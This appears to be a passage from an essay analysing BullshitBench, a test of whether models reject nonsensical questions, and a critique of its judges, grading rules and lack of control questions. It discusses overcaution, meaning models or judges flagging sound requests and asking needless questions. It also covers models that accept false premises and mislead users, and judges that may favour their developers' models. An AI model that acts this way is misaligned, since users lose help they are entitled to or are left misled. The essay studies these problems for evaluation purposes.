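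To find out how common this is, Orbis searched the 3,242 red responses for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept", and found at least one in about 6% (194) of them. The critique also gives 4.5% for what seem to be the same phrases, so the exact share is uncertain, and no person checked the matches. A wider search that included words such as "metaphor" matched 25%. Orbis relies on the 6% figure because the added words were nearly twice as common in red responses as in green ones, which makes them poor evidence that a model had noticed anything wrong.

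As a rough estimate from the published grades, moving all 194 of those responses from red to amber would raise Google's average score from 0.627 to 0.677 out of 2, DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The objection is sound for individual responses, but it hardly changes the ranking. In principle the amber grade already covers models that object and then engage, so part of the problem may be that the judges, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, don't use it enough.

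Orbis also thinks that the rules penalise long responses, because the score depends on whether the answer outweighs the objection. Across 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings, scores tended to fall as responses got longer. The correlation was −0.38, just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Length may also be a symptom of accepting a nonsensical question, because a model that rejects the question can stop after a few sentences instead of writing an answer.

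One of the critique's main examples is less convincing. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its response to a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", offered an analysis based on psychology and scored zero. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the longer response, but the quoted passage never warns the user that the question makes no sense.

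The reply to the critique, which Orbis sets out fairly, is that what matters is what the user is told. The grading rules include the question, "Would the user walk away still believing the nonsensical premise?" If a user asks about an invented medical condition, and the model remarks that the term is unusual but still recommends a treatment, the user may well follow the recommendation despite the remark.

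This reply seems right for grading responses. Somebody who asks for a cover letter to be proofread gains little from "I don't see a letter, but here are my corrections." But the reply doesn't settle what the score should be called. The charts label the results "detection rate", though a model that gets a red grade may still have detected the nonsense. Orbis proposes separate scores for noticing the fault and for telling the user about it. Testers could score judges the same way to learn whether a premise check failed because the judge missed the gap or because it noticed the gap and ignored it.

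Orbis also checked whether the judges favoured their own developers' models. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 higher than the other two judges did, which raised OpenAI's three-judge average by only about 0.09. It also scored other developers' models slightly higher than they did. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did. Orbis discloses in a companion post, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, that it did the analysis with Claude Code, a tool built on the models that lead the benchmark. The scripts and the benchmark's data are public, so others can repeat the work.

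### The cost of false alarms

Every question in BullshitBench is nonsense, so a judge that assumes a broken premise is always right to do so. Most ordinary requests have sound premises, and a premise check will wrongly flag some of them.

Take 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unanswerable, and a check that catches 80% of those 50 but also flags 5% of the other 950. These numbers are only an illustration. The check flags 40 unanswerable requests and 47 or 48 sound ones, about 88 in all. Fewer than half of the flags (46%) are right, even though the check is right about 94% of all the requests. The share of correct flags is

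*us* / (*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

where *u* is the share of requests that are unanswerable, *s* is the share of those that the check catches, and *f* is the share of sound requests that it wrongly flags. The table keeps *u* at 5% and varies the rest.

| Unanswerable requests caught | Sound requests wrongly flagged | Flags per 1,000 requests | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 88 | 46% |
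| 80% | 1% | 50 | 81% |
| 50% | 1% | 35 | 72% |
| 50% | 8% | 101 | 25% |

In Huang and colleagues' study, reasoning models caught about half of the unanswerable requests when instructed to ask questions. They also asked unnecessary questions on 0% to 2.5% of the easier problems and up to 8.3% of the harder ones. If judges behave similarly, a check by a judge could be useful on simple requests but mostly wrong on difficult ones.

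In pairwise comparison, a false alarm can change the verdict only if one of the responses asks for something or declines. Suppose again that each model independently asks for clarification a third of the time when something is missing and 2% of the time when nothing is. Then exactly one response asks in about 18 of the 40 correctly flagged pairs. If the judge would have chosen correctly in half of those without the check, the check fixes about nine verdicts. Exactly one response asks in about two of the falsely flagged pairs, so the check spoils at most two verdicts. On these assumptions, the check fixes more verdicts than it spoils, even though most of its flags are wrong.

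False alarms do more harm in direct scoring. If the rule gives no more than 3 out of 10 to any response that answers a flagged request, almost every good answer to the 47 or 48 sound requests flagged by mistake loses marks. Training on those scores would teach a model to ask needless questions. This would probably affect mainly sound requests that look incomplete, such as short follow-ups that make sense only with the previous message, because those are the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

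A second check could remove many of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both checks would flag 32 of the 40 unanswerable requests and only two or three of the sound ones, so 93% of the requests flagged twice would be unanswerable. But two runs of the same model won't make unrelated mistakes, which is also why taking the majority of five runs didn't help GPT-3.5-turbo. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as the program that looks for the quoted words. Alternatively, a person could review the flagged requests, which would mean reading 88 requests instead of all 1,000.

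### Sound requests as controls

A tester can measure false alarms only by including requests that have nothing wrong with them. BullshitBench has none, so a model that replied "This question makes no sense" every time could get full marks. A judge that gave green to every rejection would look as good as one that checked the premise.

Some real concepts sound as odd as the invented ones and would make good controls. "How does Byzantine fault tolerance work in a distributed database?" is a sensible question about how computers reach agreement when some of them fail or send false information. A company's lawyers might ask about a "poison pill", a defence against takeovers. For each question, the tester would give the judge a correct explanation and a confident rejection, such as "These terms don't belong together, so the question has no answer." The judge should prefer the explanation for these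 questions and the rejection for questions about invented concepts such as pyloric resonance.

Reporting scores separately for nonsense questions and controls exposes a judge that rewards every rejection. A combined score could hide this if the test had few controls. The judge must get the same instructions for both kinds of question, without being told which kind it is scoring. Rules that describe the question as nonsensical, as BullshitBench's do, would push a judge towards rewarding the rejection of a sound question.

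The controls should also be as difficult as the unanswerable requests. The reasoning models rarely asked needless questions about the easier maths problems, so a test with only easy controls would have missed most of the false alarms on the harder ones.

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 sound requests. About 100 unanswerable requests are enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within 8 points.

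Finally, a premise check may make a judge refuse to give a verdict more often. Leaving out the refusals could make the check look better than it is, because the judge is more likely to refuse on some requests than on others. *JudgeSense* raises this problem for any change of wording that affects whether a judge answers. If a judge gets 60 of 100 verdicts right before the check, it might afterwards get 56 right, get 24 wrong and refuse 20 times. Its accuracy on the verdicts it gives would rise from 60% to 70%, even though it would give four fewer correct verdicts.
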